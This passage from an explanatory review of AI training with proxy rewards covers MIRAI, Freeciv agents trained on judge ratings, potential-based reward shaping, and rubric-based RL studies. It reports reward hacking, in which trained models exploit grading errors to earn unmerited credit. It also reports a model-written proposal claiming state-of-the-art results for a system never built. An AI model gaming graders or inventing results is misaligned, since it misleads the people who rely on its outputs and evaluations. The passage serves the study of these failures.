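Kale and colleagues did not collect human ratings, carry out any of the ideas or wait for citations. In one of their printed examples, the trained model generated a proposal for a system to detect faked faces, including a claim of state-of-the-art results on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had built the system. The judge praised the proposal for being specific. One example cannot show how common such claims are, but this is what one would expect from a model that has learned to sound like a highly cited paper.

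*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) selects ideas by predicted impact without training the model that writes them. It predicts a paper's citations and its PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers, using only the title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with five-year citations and 0.47 with five-year PageRank.

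Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 proposals by combining older and newer papers, and MIRAI chose the one with the highest predicted impact. If the correlation of 0.47 held among these proposals, the chosen one should be 0.47 × 2.07 = 0.97 standard deviations above average. Its actual advantage is probably smaller, because the proposals share an older paper and so differ less than papers in general. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 partly because a longer list would make it more likely that the winner scored highest because of a weakness in MIRAI.

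They compared three methods in 300 trials, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI's choice against no selection | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| MIRAI's choice against Claude's choice | 22% | 62% | 16% |
| Claude's choice against no selection | 70% | 16% | 14% |

Compared with no selection, MIRAI's choices scored higher for significance and slightly higher for clarity, but no higher for novelty or technical soundness. The method without selection also drew its newer papers at random, while the other two drew them from a pool that MIRAI or Claude had rated highly, so some of the advantage may come from better starting material.

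MIRAI scored its own choices above Claude's in 96% of trials, which was almost inevitable because it had used those scores to pick them. GPT-5.4 preferred Claude's choices, which is more independent evidence, but two language models may favour similar proposals. As with the ideas from Kale and colleagues, nobody has tested whether either set of proposals would lead to more citations or better research.

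### Three rewards for a Freeciv agent

Each game of Freeciv ends with a known outcome, so researchers can check how training on an interim signal affects it. Liu and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with three different rewards: the final score, the current score during play, and ratings from their judge, which was trained on replays. Training began with the last 20 turns of the game, then extended to the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. Each agent kept the same reward from phase to phase and resumed training where it had left off. The last phase added two agents, one rewarded with the current score early in the game and the other with the final score. Both were rewarded with the judge's ratings later in the game.

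The table shows the average gain in final score over each phase, from three repetitions on 45 starting positions that the agents had not trained on. The last column shows the score in full games after all training.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left | Full-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.2 |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.3 |
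| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.3 |
| Current score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.4 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.4 |

The judge did best in the phase that began with 80 turns left. At that point, if two games began from the same start, the one with the higher current score often finishes with the lower score. The judge's gain in that phase was 8.94 points, 77% more than the final-score reward's, and it was ahead in all three repetitions.

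But the agents entered that phase with unequal training. In the previous phase, the agent trained on the final score had gained 7.11 points, and the one trained by the judge only 3.61. Over both phases, they gained about 12.2 and 12.6 points respectively. These totals are rough because each phase used different positions, but much of the judge-trained agent's advantage may have been catching up. The current-score agent gained only about 4.5 points over the same two phases, so its weakness is harder to attribute to unequal earlier training.

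The full-game scores support this reading. All five trained agents scored far above the untrained model's 7.4, and four of them finished within about a point of each other. Subtracting each agent's last gain from its full-game score suggests that the final-score agent began the last phase at about 20.3 and the two mixed-reward agents at 17.2 and 18.2. The mixed-reward agents gained more partly because they started lower.

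These starting figures are uncertain. Both mixed-reward agents continued from the same checkpoints (saved versions of the agent) as the judge-only agent, so their starting figures should match its 18.5. A difference of about a point between rewards therefore means little.

The fairest comparison is among those three agents, because they had the same start. The two agents with mixed rewards gained more than the one with the judge alone in every repetition, by 2.4 points on average. The judge ranks early positions badly, so it makes sense to use another signal for the first 30 turns or so.

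Liu and colleagues also built in a check against Goodhart's law. As the agent improved, they replaced the positions that the judge uses for comparison, and accepted a new set only if the resulting ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.2 with the final scores of recent games. This is a weak requirement, but it uses games from the current agent, so it can detect when the ratings stop predicting final scores during training.

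The real outcome was still necessary. In one test with 40 turns left, the judge's rating of the last position replaced the final score, and the agent did not improve. That agent started from the untrained model while the others had already completed a phase, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

### Interim rewards that cancel out

A developer can add interim rewards without changing which strategy is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The method is *potential-based reward shaping*. The developer assigns a number, the potential Φ(s), to every state s of the task, and pays the agent for changes in it:

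F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With γ = 1, the rewards over three steps add up to

(Φ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the discounted total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) - Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of every run, only -Φ(s₀) is left. This shifts the total for every strategy with the same start by the same amount, so their order cannot change.

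Suppose two simulated companies each start with $1 million, and the potential is the current cash balance. One invests and the other saves. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Invests | Saves |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on day 250 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Final cash | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Final cash plus a bonus equal to the day-250 balance | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Shaping reward up to day 250 | -0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shaping reward after day 250 | -0.6 | -1.1 |
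| Final cash plus shaping rewards | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The plain bonus makes saving score higher than investing. Shaping later subtracts whatever the agent earned for its day-250 balance, so investing stays ahead by 0.3, the difference in final cash. This ranking holds even if the potential is a bad signal, although a bad one can slow learning.

The same cancellation stops an agent from collecting a reward repeatedly. If a Freeciv player received a fixed bonus for each new city, it could gain by losing a city and founding it again. Shaping removes this gain because it subtracts as much reward for the loss as it adds for the second founding.

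Graders used in practice often violate the conditions for this result. Many reward the level of a score at each checkpoint instead of the change, as the plain bonus does. If a developer stops the run on day 250 without subtracting the remaining potential, the agent that saves has gained 0.1 and the one that invests has lost 0.4. The result also requires rewarding the agent for the real outcome. If the grader's score is the only reward, the agent has nothing to learn from when the score cancels out, and otherwise learns to maximize the score itself.

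The agent also has to learn from the whole sum of rewards. In the Freeciv experiment, later changes in the judge's rating counted less towards the credit a decision received. A change immediately after the decision had full weight, one ten decisions later had a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the correction from the real final score had a weight of only 0.005 if the game ended 50 decisions later. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting because with equal weights the intermediate ratings would cancel and the judge would provide only a baseline. The unequal weights let the agent learn from the judge's ratings, but errors in those ratings can then affect what it learns.

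Scores and cash balances have an advantage over proxies here because they become the outcome at the end of the run. If an agent's reward each turn is the increase in its score, its rewards over a complete game add up to the final score minus the starting score. Rewarding progress is then the same as rewarding the result, provided the run continues to the end and the agent takes the whole run into account. This may help explain why the current-score reward did as well as the final-score reward in full games.

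### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

Developers often train models on open-ended questions with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of the results, so an answer that meets only some of the criteria earns partial credit.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which makes it too expensive to use on every answer during training.

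On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. A judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because the error would shift its curve up or down without changing the curve's direction. The stronger judge's own errors could have grown during training, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers became more uniform and formulaic.

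Noise in selection does not explain the decline either. In the bell-curve model, selecting more strictly on a weak signal brings diminishing gains but never makes the outcome worse. Leo Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2022 with reward models, which learn to score answers without a written rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show which grading errors the trained model learns to exploit. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and used three frontier models to check whether its answers met them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training judge's typical errors were giving credit to answers that met only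 half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the three models on 83% of medical criteria. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it, because training reinforces whatever earns more credit, including credit the judge awards by mistake.

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped considerably. It had agreed with the three models on 92% of criteria, and when it was used in training, the rejected share of new medical credits stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge was still improving at the end, while the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

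Even the stronger judge could not correct for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. More accurate grading would not solve this, because the rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included and barely penalised errors or padding.

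The two studies are not fully independent, since researchers at Scale AI worked on both and both used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more controlled approach, planting known biases in a judge so that researchers can observe how a model comes to exploit them during training.

Yang and colleagues propose a partial remedy: leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the same easy points aren't available every time. The peaks hardly changed, but on the science questions the decline after the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 or 16.4, depending on how many criteria they left out, and the final score was about 53% instead of 46%.

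Stopping at the right time would have helped much more than the remedy. Without the remedy, the stronger judge's score on the science questions reached 67.5% near step 200, about 14 points higher than at step 600 with the remedy. The training judge's score could not have shown when to stop, because it was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes less computing than a panel of strong judges, which is how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. In their four training runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.
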